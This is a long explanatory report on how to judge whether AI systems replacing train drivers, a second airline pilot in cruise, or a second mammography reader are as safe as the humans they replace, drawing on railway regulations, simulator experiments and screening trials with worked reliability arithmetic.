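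Using different methods for the two checks doesn't help in fog if both rely on cameras that can't see through it. Gleirscher and colleagues rely on the sensors to detect when their view is poor, and expect radar or laser ranging to reduce the risk further. Separate training data can help for the same reason as separate sensors, since two models can't correct a gap that both datasets share. A non-AI signal may be worth more than its average effect suggests. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that overall measures of independence can miss the value of a signal that helps mainly in a few cases, such as close votes that one more ballot could change.

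To find out whether two checks are independent, the organisation has to test both on the same cases and count the double failures. Suppose that each fails 100 of 1,000 tests. If they were independent, they should fail together on about

100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 tests

If the two checks fail together on 60 tests, Yang and Park's formula gives a = (60 − 10)/(100 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56, slightly more than THERP's high dependence. Some of this dependence may come from tests that would be hard for anyone. Knowing this helps when looking for a remedy, but the dependence still belongs in the assessment because both checks will fail on the hard cases in real operation too.

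Dependence between reliable checks is harder to test for because the checks seldom fail. If each fails once in a hundred times, 1,000 tests will produce about ten failures of the first check. With high dependence, the second would almost certainly fail alongside it at least once, so seeing no double failures would rule out high dependence. With low dependence, there is a better than even chance of seeing none, even though double failures are six times as likely as under independence. An assessor with only this much evidence should use at least the figure for low dependence.

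The gas tank has only one event in ten years, so the company can't wait for experience. It can instead trace what the AI's two jobs share, and then stage events by cutting off sensors, stopping the software or feeding it false readings, with the real tank safely isolated. If the AI still responds in 36 staged events out of 36, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 8% of such events would disable it:

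0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05

The AI matches the old operator at roughly that level. The result holds only if the staged events resemble the real ones.

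## Can the replaced human serve as the safety benchmark?

To show that an AI is at least as safe as the person it replaces, an organisation has to know how safe that person was. HSE can offer a conventional figure for an operator who answers alarms. There are few published measurements for a train driver who watches the track, and railway engineers disagree about how to use them.

Both sides of this disagreement work under EU Regulation 402/2013, which sets out how a railway must assess a significant change but lets it choose how to show that the risk is acceptable. Some engineers want to use the driver as the benchmark, which is similar to like-for-like substitution. Others want to calculate the risk of a driverless train directly, which is closer to a full reassessment.

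### Three ways to accept a risk

Annex I of the regulation gives three ways to judge a risk, and a railway can combine them. It can follow a code of practice, a widely accepted set of rules such as a technical standard. It can compare the new system with a reference system, an existing one that is "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". Or it can use explicit risk estimation, working out how often a hazard would arise and how severe the harm would be.

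Codes of practice are little help with an AI that watches the track. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in railways or any other industry. The existing software standards also require evidence that means little for a neural network. For example, developers usually have to measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because untested code may contain faults. A neural network runs much the same code for every image, so testing it on one randomly chosen image can give a high coverage score.

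That leaves the reference system and explicit estimation. A reference system has to meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country that is making the change.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- Its operational conditions are similar.
- Its environmental conditions are similar.

More than 80 metro lines in 48 cities run without staff on board, according to Winkler-Höhn, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr*. These metros are an obvious candidate for a benchmark, but Thomas and Conrad think that only selected safety targets can carry over to a regional line. Metros run on closed tracks, where barriers keep people and objects out, while a regional line has level crossings, trees and trespassers.

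### The driver as a reference system

Tagiew and Balaji propose the human driver instead. They work at a research centre attached to Germany's Federal Railway Authority, though their paper does not state the authority's official position. A driver already does the job on the same lines and in the same weather, so the last two conditions are easy to meet. The regulation requires only similar functions, so the AI doesn't have to reproduce everything a driver can do. Developers list the driver's functions and work out which ones the technical system will perform.

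The interfaces also have to be similar. Tagiew and Balaji consider this obvious for the outputs. For the inputs, they report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye. An AI that uses such cameras would then need only a "rather simple performance comparison" with the driver for each function.

If a train uses laser ranging, its input no longer resembles that of a human eye, and the railway has to show an equivalent level of safety through another reference system, a code of practice or explicit estimation. But developers add such sensors to make the train see better. *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a German test train with six laser scanners, two infrared cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as ordinary cameras. Taken literally, the simple route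 of using the human driver as the benchmark favours the train whose sensors are most like human eyes, even if another train sees better.

### Working out the risk instead

By contrast, the planners of ATO-Risk, a project funded by the same research centre, expected that many hazards of driverless trains would need explicit estimation, because main lines had neither a code of practice nor a reference system for them. They planned to use metros as a reference only in exceptional cases.

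The plan was to divide driving into protective functions, such as keeping the train from hitting obstacles, and to ask how each could fail, how severe the resulting accident would be, and what else might prevent it. The answers determine a safety requirement that is the same whether relays or AI perform the function. Germany had too little data for precise estimates, so the chosen method sorts severity and other factors into categories.

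Thomas and Conrad report that the resulting safety integrity levels ranged from 1 up to 3 in exceptional cases. In railway standards, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 3 at most one in 10 million hours.

Explicit estimation can include hazards that no driver ever posed, such as a software fault that affects every train at once. It also needs more guesses, including how often people and objects end up in front of trains.

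Both positions require finding out how well drivers perform. The planners of ATO-Risk also wanted to check that their requirements would not make the railway less safe than it is with drivers, and for that they needed an estimate of human reliability. They noticed, too, that a few existing risk analyses of other railway equipment rely on staff to reduce the risk. Those analyses stay valid only if the automation takes over what the staff were doing. The planners did not expect this to add much, because the analyses had given staff only cautious credit. Tagiew and Balaji accept that a system with unfamiliar sensors may need explicit estimation, but they want to measure human performance even then.

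### How well do drivers spot obstacles?

A sister project, ATO-Sense, tried to measure this. *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which qualified train drivers had to watch the track and sound the horn when an object appeared. The objects were orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, that appeared about 800 metres ahead of a train moving at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The data contain 711 decisions, 424 from 25 drivers at the German Aerospace Center and 287 from 18 drivers at the Technical University of Berlin. Size, contrast and speed all affected reaction times, and size had at least twice as much effect as contrast.

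The published data don't report how many cubes the drivers missed, which is the number a safety assessor would want first. The design of the Berlin study gives a rough idea. Each driver should have met 17 cubes:

18 × 17 = 306 cubes

The record contains 287 decisions, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. The drivers may have missed those cubes, or the researchers may have lost or discarded the recordings. The drivers therefore missed between 0% and about 6% of the cubes.

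The drivers probably performed better in the simulators than they would on a real line, where obstacles are much rarer and a driver's attention may wander. At the Aerospace Center, a driver met eight cubes in about 35 minutes and knew what to look for. The drivers also knew that they would not hit a cube and didn't have to brake. The reaction times also depend on the equipment, since a cube of the same size looked nearly twice as large in one simulator as in the other. Milius and colleagues offer a model for predicting drivers' performance in particular situations, but they did not set out to derive binding targets from it.

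Tagiew and Balaji collect other researchers' measurements of how far away drivers notice things. In German field experiments, the median distance was 240 metres for a person in daylight and 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket. At night it was under 60 metres, with or without the jacket. Japanese accident records give a median of only 30 metres for fallen rocks. That figure may be so low because accident records leave out most of the rocks that drivers saw in time.

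Seeing an obstacle is not enough if the train can't stop. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, calculate stopping distances for a Dutch passenger train, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 1.1 metres per second squared. For a speed of v metres per second, the distance in metres is

v × 1 + v² / (2 × 1.1)

At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, this comes to 247 metres. A driver who notices a person at 240 metres and reacts within a second will therefore not quite stop in time. Regional trains often run faster than 80 km/h.

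Drivers avoid few collisions. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. It found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions.

### Three numbers for one driver

An engineer who wants a target "as good as a driver" can choose between very different figures. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours. The safe.trAIn project, which studied a driverless regional train, settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. The engineer could also derive a figure from the accident data.

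| Figure | What it counts | What an AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | Errors over time | Make at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours |
| 1% failure on demand | Obstacles missed | Detect 99 of every 100 obstacles |
| 28% of collisions avoided | Outcomes in good visibility | Prevent 28 of every 100 collisions |

Nobody can convert one of these into another without further assumptions. Suppose that an AI's error leaves it unable to see obstacles for an hour. The chance that it is blind when an obstacle appears is then

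0.001 × 1 = 0.001

which is ten times stricter than the safe.trAIn target. If the fault lasts ten hours before anyone notices, the chance is 0.01, exactly the safe.trAIn target. So an hourly error rate is of little use until somebody says how long an error lasts.

The 1% and the 28% can even describe the same driver. Imagine 100 people on the track in good visibility, 29 of them far enough away for the train to stop (a made-up figure). A driver who notices 99% of people prevents

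29 × 0.99 ≈ 29 collisions

and hits the other 71, nearly all of whom the driver saw. Now give an AI better sensors, so that the train could stop for 58 of the 100, but let it overlook every second person. It also prevents 29 collisions. By the accident figures it is as good as the driver, although it misses 50 times as many people as safe.trAIn would allow.

Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a talk about the project, explains why it chose a probability per obstacle. Regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so an hourly rate says little about how the system copes with one. The developers treat the probability of failure as the share of obstacles that the system misses, and they measure it on recorded scenarios where the right answer is known. This seems the most practical of the three, because a test team can present a detector with as many obstacles as it likes. To be 95% confident that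 it misses fewer than 1%, the team needs about 300 in a row without a miss:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The team also has to specify the minimum distance at which the system must detect an obstacle. Otherwise, an AI could meet the 1% target by detecting people just before it hits them.

Matching the driver's collision record would be much easier, but the public might not accept a machine that does no better. Zeller describes two safety objectives: detecting heavy obstacles that could hurt passengers, and detecting people on the track. Zeller links the first to a German operating rule that drivers must prevent harm from the train, and says the second is probably necessary for public acceptance. Thomas and Conrad conclude from the accident figures that engineers need to rethink using the driver as a reference system.

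### Where the 1% came from

The sources disagree about which method produced the 1%. Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system, under the heading "overall as good as driver", while Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit risk estimation. Both sources base it on ATO-Risk and further considerations.

Either origin is plausible. Suppose that a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours (a made-up figure). A 1% probability of failure then means

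0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 missed obstacles per hour

or one in 100,000 hours, which is just the limit for safety integrity level 1. An explicit estimate could therefore have produced the target. But the ATO-Risk report also contains a table of human error probabilities for detecting obstacles, so the 1% could equally be an estimate of how often drivers miss them. Its authors obtained those probabilities by human reliability analysis, a theoretical method that Tagiew and Balaji rank as the least realistic way to measure a driver.

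How the target was derived matters when new evidence arrives. If a study showed that drivers miss 5% of obstacles, a target based on comparison with the driver could rise to 5%, while one based on explicit estimation would not change. If obstacles turned out to be ten times as common as expected, the explicitly estimated target would tighten to 0.1%, and the one based on comparison would stay the same. A railway can't tell which of these findings affects its target unless it knows how the target was derived.

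### Noticing a collision

All these figures are about avoiding collisions, but a driver also has to notice when one has happened, stop, and get help. Winkler-Höhn and colleagues explain that drivers notice collisions partly by hearing and partly through the inner ear, which registers jolts and vibration. They find that current automation projects have largely ignored this ability and concentrated on replacing the driver's vision. A train with excellent obstacle detection might therefore hit someone in a blind spot and continue to the next station.

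When engineers began to study the problem for Germany's railway in 2019, they found no published data on the forces that act on a train when it hits or runs over something, so they ran tests to produce some. They fired objects at parts of a train's front, dropped weights on the protective guard beneath it, and ran a flat wagon over bones, roof tiles, a bicycle, a shopping trolley and other objects. One series of tests included 168 of these wagon runs.

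A run-over is easiest to detect if the object lifts the wheel. The signal is strongest when the wheel drops back onto the rail, not when it hits the object. On a smooth main line, sensors can distinguish this signal from ordinary vibration, but on a worn branch line they can detect only very large events. The threshold for detecting a collision at the front of the train also has to vary with track quality. This seriously limits detection on a regional railway, where many lines may be rough.

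It is hard to say whether the sensors are as good as a driver, because ATO-Sense did not measure how reliably drivers feel an impact. The project tested only sight because about 69% of a driver's tasks involve visual perception, which was a sensible place to start. But like a driving test, a function-by-function comparison covers only the functions that somebody has listed and measured.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, covers passenger trains with no staff on board in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). The regulator asks railways to consider matters that a driver's presence deals with indirectly, such as noticing track defects, infrastructure failures and severe weather, or responding to how passengers behave. Whatever replaces the driver must achieve an outcome "at least as good".

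Some of the guidance turns these duties into specific requirements. The train has to detect its own derailment and brake. At the end of the line, a person or a system has to check that no passengers are left on board before the train goes to the depot. If unattended trains have not run for more than 24 hours, the railway has to send another kind of train, or an unattended one without passengers, along the whole line to check that it is clear before unattended trains carry passengers again. A driver on the first service after a closure could have done some of that checking by looking out of the window.

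### Fencing the track

Comparing the AI with a driver can also make the assessor overlook cheaper or better solutions. The assessor asks whether the AI sees people on the track as well as a driver does, when it might be easier to keep people off the track. Metros did this, which is one reason they could run without drivers long before machine learning was good enough to help.

Take a stretch of line where ten people a year end up in front of a train (made-up figures, apart from the driver's 28%). The driver prevents 28% of the collisions and the AI only 20%:

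driver: 10 × 0.72 = 7.2 collisions

AI: 10 × 0.8 = 8 collisions

The AI fails the comparison. Now the railway puts up a fence that keeps half of these people out:

AI and fence: 5 × 0.8 = 4 collisions

The new system is much safer than the old one, even though its detector is worse than the driver. A driver with a fence would have only 3.6 collisions, which is a fair argument for building the fence even if the driver stays. But the usual requirement is that a new system be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and the old system had no fence.

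Whether the AI in this example is acceptable depends on whether the railway must compare whole systems or individual functions. The Office of Rail and Road says that the digital system as a whole must do at least as well as human drivers and signallers. The fenced line could pass that test if the assessor counts the fence as part of the system. The same guidance also expects technical systems that take over human functions to perform at least as well as people did, which would rule the AI out if applied to each function separately. Comparing whole systems seems better, since people care about being hit by a train and not about which component should have prevented it. But the assessor must then analyse the fence, the train and the control room together, which is much of the work of a full reassessment.

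Under the guidance on platforms, a barrier can change the AI's task. At an open platform, the system has to check the whole length of the gap between platform and train before departure. With platform barriers, it can concentrate on the places where passengers get on and off, including the space between the barrier and the train. The track ahead has to be clear in both cases.

Fences can't stop a tree from falling on the line or keep cars off a level crossing, and fencing an entire regional network might cost more than employing drivers. A railway could fence only the places where people often cross. It could also install obstacle detectors beside the track at level crossings and sharp curves, or run its driverless trains more slowly.

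### Trials with a driver on board

The Dutch trial shows how much difference speed makes. Between June and September 2025, Braakman and colleagues ran a passenger train without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede, in ordinary traffic. The train completed 49 automatic runs, covering about 392 kilometres in nine and three-quarter hours. A safety driver on board could take over.

In tests with the train standing still, its stereo camera consistently detected a mannequin in a reflective vest up to 50 metres away. Adding a laser scanner and a zoom camera extended this to 70 metres, but the moving train used only the stereo camera. In the German field experiments, drivers noticed a person in a safety jacket at a median of 400 metres by day. A reliable range is not quite the same measure as a median, but the AI clearly detects people at much shorter distances than a driver does in daylight.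 The comparison might differ at night, when the drivers' median falls below 60 metres, but the Dutch tests took place by day.

Braakman and colleagues calculate that 50 metres is enough to stop from 34 km/h. The same formula gives about 583 metres at 125 km/h, the line speed between the two towns, so the safety driver was still doing essential work on the open line. In the shunting yard, where the limit is 20 km/h, the train needs only 20 metres to stop, and a driver's ability to see someone at 400 metres adds nothing. An assessor who insisted that the AI match the driver's eyesight would reject it for a job it might do perfectly well. Explicit estimation is more useful here because the assessor checks whether the AI can see far enough for the train to stop.

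Once the engineers had fixed some early problems, the system missed no obstacles in the moving tests. But they tested obstacle detection at only 20 km/h in good weather, and they report at least ten runs with mannequins. Ten successes out of ten would give 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than 26% of people:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

That is far short of the roughly 300 successes that the safe.trAIn target would need. To support a rate of one error in 1,000 hours, the train would have to run without a dangerous error for about 3,000 hours rather than ten.

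The train also reacted to things that were not in its way. It slowed for people standing behind the safety line on platforms, and in curves it mistook trains on the next track for obstacles. Most drivers would not have made these mistakes. A benchmark that counts only missed obstacles would not record them, although Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals for such systems. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside yards and stations, and adding detectors beside the track. They do not consider the train ready for regular driverless service.

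In Germany's AutomatedTrain project, Weinbeer and colleagues have been running a converted train on public track since February 2026, on the Stuttgart suburban network between Esslingen and Kirchheim unter Teck. A driver operates the train, and the AI obstacle detection system has no access to the controls. The safety assessment covered 50 separate points. Many were relevant to safety, but none amounted to a significant change under the regulation. Existing codes of practice were enough to deal with the hazards because the driver was still driving, though they are of little use for an AI that replaces the driver.

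The project chose a different train for its driverless demonstration, at a test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. heise online's *Projekt Automated Train demonstriert automatischen Zugverkehr* (2026) reported in September that the project had shown a train being prepared for service automatically. Moving empty trains in and out of storage is a sensible first use, since they carry no passengers and can run slowly.

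The Stuttgart runs could also help establish how good drivers are. The train carries a test module that works out how it would respond to an object, for example by sounding the horn or braking hard, but cannot carry out that response. Researchers could compare the module's decisions with what the driver did at the same moment, on a real line with real distractions. They would need many runs, because obstacles are rare, and a person would have to check the recordings for anything that both the driver and the AI missed. But they could then count the drivers' misses, which the simulator data leave out.

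## What have studies found when the second pilot or second reader was replaced?

A train driver usually works alone, which is one reason nobody counts the obstacles that drivers miss. In an airline cockpit, two pilots check each other's work. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images, examine the same X-rays. A second expert is expensive, and developers in both fields have proposed automating part of that person's work.

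### One pilot for the cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial jet flights. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, which aims to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, both pilots would still fly the takeoff and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The aircraft manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to have aircraft approved for this, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that crews could organise their time in the cockpit better.

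Automation would take over the sleeping pilot's tasks. The autopilot would stay on, and the aircraft would automatically avoid other traffic and, if the cabin lost pressure, descend. Another system would monitor the pilot on duty for signs of illness or sleep. Much of this is conventional automation, though the monitoring system would probably rely on AI.

EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, and the main results appeared in June 2025. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether flights with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as today's flights. They first described how two pilots deal with events such as an engine failure, a fire or a sick passenger, then worked out what would change for each event with only one pilot at the controls. This was a partial reassessment, since the researchers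 redid each entry but kept the list of events largely the same.

During a fuel leak today, one pilot carries out the procedure and the other checks it. A lone pilot has nobody to check their work, so the researchers conclude that equivalent safety requires an aircraft system or a procedure that does the checking. They reach much the same conclusion for an engine failure, a closed airspace and a storm on the route. They also drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

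EASA concludes that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

### Fourteen crews in two simulators

The larger experiment took place in September 2024 in a simulator of the Airbus A350, a long-haul jet. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes nine crews who each flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill on the way to Buenos Aires, and in the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems over the North Atlantic. The captains waited outside the simulator and returned about two minutes after the lone co-pilot called for help. They were then supposed to do nothing for the rest of a 15-minute period, as if they had just woken up.

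In eight of the 18 runs, the co-pilot chose an airport to divert to before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later corrected four of those choices. One co-pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that a runway restriction would mean landing with a strong tailwind, and recognised the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another switched off the autopilot by accident and found out when a warning came on. But every co-pilot completed the hydraulic failure checklist correctly. Several pilots said that the A350's automation made this manageable and that it would have been much harder in an older aircraft.

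These results are difficult to interpret because no crew flew the same scenarios with two pilots on duty throughout. Two pilots might have chosen Lisbon at first too. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch say they had too few crews to estimate how likely any hazard is.

The smaller experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator and let the resting pilot actually sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, planned to test ten crews twice each. After ten months of advertising they had five crews, each tested once. The test day began at three in the morning, and the pilots were not paid. For two crews, the captain flew alone for two and a half hours as planned. In the scenario for the other three, an airport closure ended the rest early, and an engine caught fire about four minutes after the co-pilot woke up.

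The three crews with a newly woken co-pilot took about as long as the other crews to complete the urgent steps. All three put out the fire, although in one crew the co-pilot did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. With only three such crews, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

One overlooked runway restriction is enough to show that such a problem can happen, but an experiment of this size can't show that it is rare.

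### What the sleeping pilot was there for

Automation can fly the aircraft during cruise, and mostly does so already. EASA lists five areas of concern, none of which is about keeping the aircraft on course.

**Incapacitation.** A pilot who collapses or becomes confused has a colleague in the next seat who is likely to notice. In a simulation from 1971, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten, Zon and Roelen want any monitoring system to perform similarly. They found no single instrument that can detect every kind of incapacitation. If a member of the cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes instead, a collapsed pilot would wait on average

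15 / 2 = 7.5 minutes

or five times as long. A pilot who was awake but confused might get through several visits, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Subtle incapacitation is also much more common than a collapse. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, report that pilots in the survey had noticed it in a colleague about twice in 1,000 flight hours. Over two and a half hours alone, that comes to

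2.5 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.005

or once in 200 such periods. The figure is rough, since the survey did not define the term and the answers seem to include pilots who were just very tired. It also leaves out every case that the colleague missed.

The same report cites American accident data from the 1980s. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and similar flights, pilots became incapacitated 32 times and 32 people died, all on single-pilot flights. Those flights had no second pilot on board to wake, so the comparison probably exaggerates the danger of the new proposal.

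Even the medical standards for pilots assume a colleague. Under a long-standing guideline called the 1% rule, a pilot may fly with up to a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about one in a million per hour. In the usual derivation, only a tenth of the flight is close enough to the ground to be critical, and the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case in a hundred:

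0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001 accidents per hour

or one in a billion hours. The cruise adds nothing to this sum because someone is there to take over. Now suppose that, when a lone pilot collapses in the cruise, the monitoring system or the waking colleague fails one time in a hundred (a made-up figure). Each hour alone then carries a risk of

0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001 accidents

which is ten times as high. Simons and Maher (2025) argue that flying alone in the cruise would need a new way of assessing medical risk. Someone who checked only the aircraft's automation would have had no reason to open the medical standards.

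**Fatigue and drowsiness.** Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had slept only about three and a half hours the night before, and the experiment's rules barred coffee and food. Without a comparison group of ordinary crews, it is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone. According to the debriefing, the arrangement itself did lead captains to move about less and call the cabin less often than they wanted to, because they were afraid of waking their colleague.

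**Sleep inertia** is the grogginess that follows waking, and earlier studies suggest it can last up to 35 minutes. The new arrangement makes it a much bigger hazard, because the person who is supposed to help in an emergency may be asleep when it starts. The returning captain was supposed to wait 15 minutes before doing anything, but did not fully keep to this rule in 11 of the 18 runs on the A350. Some captains started on landing calculations to help the co-pilot. Several said a fixed wait was unrealistic, particularly for a captain, who is responsible for the flight. They may have been right to help, but people are poor judges of their own grogginess, so an assessor can't rely on either the rule or the pilot's judgment.

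Sometimes there is no time to wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act. In that time, the sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and find the mask.

**Cross-checks.** Airline procedures spell out the second pilot's cross-checks, so an analyst with a list of that pilot's duties would have found them. Software could take over some of the checking, for example by confirming that a pilot is about to switch off the right pump. Questioning a decision, such as the choice of Lisbon, is harder to automate. Pilots in the A350 experiment suggested a system that proposes airports based on the weather, the runway and the state of the aircraft. That would give a lone pilot a second opinion, though one that depends on the same weather reports. Rutten, Zon and Roelen had found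 no solution that makes up for the missing checks.

**Toilet breaks.** A co-pilot's presence lets the captain go to the toilet, though no list of a co-pilot's duties includes this. When one pilot flies alone while the other rests, the lone pilot can't leave the seat for up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than two hours apart on average. A lone pilot who can't wait has to wake the other, and for a few minutes the aircraft has one pilot in the toilet and one half awake. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

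### Not shown to be safe

The manufacturers had not given Rutten, Zon and Roelen details of the planned systems, so the researchers say repeatedly that they can't estimate how effective those systems would be. With the most important parts of the proposal missing, it would have been surprising if they had found it equivalent. The result is a good reason to withhold approval, but it does not show that flying with one pilot in the cruise would cause more accidents.

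Even with two pilots on board, sometimes only one is awake, because pilots may take a short nap in the cockpit when they are unexpectedly tired. Hilditch (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline and found that they did this on 46% of 239 flights. European guidance limits these naps to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for about three times as long, and the period would be planned in advance. This is still a substantial change, but a fair comparison has to include the naps. If a toilet break by the lone pilot is unsafe under the proposal, it may also be unsafe during a nap today.

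Some versions of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, require two pilots. In 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow specially trained pilots to fly them alone, partly because no data specifically showed that this was less safe. It ended the practice in September 2026. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), over 18 years, jets that required two pilots but flew with one had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations certified for a single pilot.

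Both groups flew with one pilot, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of removing the second. The comparison suggests that it matters whether a cockpit and its approval were meant for a single pilot, though even that is uncertain. The FAA calculated the rates per aircraft, which makes jets that fly more hours look worse. It also found widespread violations among the training providers, including falsified records, so poor training may explain part of the difference. The case does show that it can take a long time to settle such a question with accident data. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the FAA was considering a way to let single pilots fly these jets again. This time they would need a supplemental type certificate, an approval for a modified aircraft, which would shift attention from the pilot's training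 to the cockpit.

EASA had already moved its own decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It now wants manufacturers to put the new technology into cockpits with two pilots first and prove its benefit there. This order is sensible because a monitoring system and a human colleague can watch the same pilot on the same flight, so researchers can count which of them notices a problem first, and the colleague is still awake if the system fails. The plan is awkward for manufacturers, though, because if the technology makes flights with two pilots safer, a lone pilot will have to match a higher standard.

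Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that companies demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne in September 2026, and that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation. Such requirements could establish whether an AI co-pilot does what its developers promise, but they would not by themselves settle what happens when the human pilot has to leave the cockpit, for example to use the toilet.

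### AI in the second reader's chair

In breast screening, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) separately. If either sees something suspicious, colleagues discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. An AI could replace one of the two radiologists.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) compared two radiologists with one radiologist and an AI in a Stockholm study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and a discussion followed if any of the three flagged a case. The researchers then worked out what each combination of readers would have found. Of the 269 cancers the three found together, the two radiologists had flagged 250, and one radiologist and the AI had flagged 261.

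So the swap comes out slightly ahead, but the total hides some movement in both directions:

found by the AI and neither radiologist: 269 − 250 = 19

found only by the radiologist whom the AI would replace: 269 − 261 = 8

The clinic would detect 19 more cancers but miss eight that it would otherwise have found. The two groups are different women, and to an assessor they represent different kinds of error. If the eight cancers had something in common, such as being a type of tumour that the AI tends to miss, the programme would consistently miss cancers of that kind.

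Each radiologist in this study knew that another radiologist would read the same images, and the discussion panel had the opinions of both radiologists and the AI. If the AI actually replaced one radiologist, the other might rely on it or become more anxious about missing something, and the panel would have one fewer opinion to consider. Researchers also counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged, so the comparison leaves out any cancer that all three missed.

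Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) used old records instead, in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading in breast cancer screening on 275,900 mammograms*. They replaced the second reader's recorded opinion with the AI's and found that accuracy held up. But the two readers now disagreed more often, and the share of cases that needed another person to decide rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Per 100 women, the radiologists' work would change from

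two radiologists: 200 + 3.3 = 203.3 readings

one radiologist and AI: 100 + 12.3 = 112.3 readings

Overall, there is 45% less work, but whoever settles the disagreements has almost four times as much. A clinic that planned its staffing around the second reader alone would have too few people to settle them. Another drawback of using old records is that if the AI flags a woman whom nobody called back at the time, she did not have the tests that would have shown whether the AI was right.

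### Changing who reads which image

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram, rather than having the AI replace a reader. From April 2021, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

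A person therefore still looked at every image, and the AI determined where a second person's time would go. About one examination in ten gets the top score, so 100 women need roughly

90 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 110 readings

compared with 200 before. The actual fall in the radiologists' reading workload was 44%, according to a report on the results by the medical news service ecancer (2026).

Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Radiologists overlooked some of these at the earlier screening, and others had not yet grown enough to be seen. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, or 12% fewer per woman. The difference was not statistically significant,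 with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result just met that condition. It supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this outcome, but leaves open whether it is better. Demonstrating equivalence requires setting the largest acceptable difference in advance, then collecting enough cases to rule out a larger one. The aviation study had no such margin and no number to compare with one.

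The trial's most quoted result is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. It rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) gives the number of cancers found at screening, so the calculation is easy to follow:

two radiologists: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

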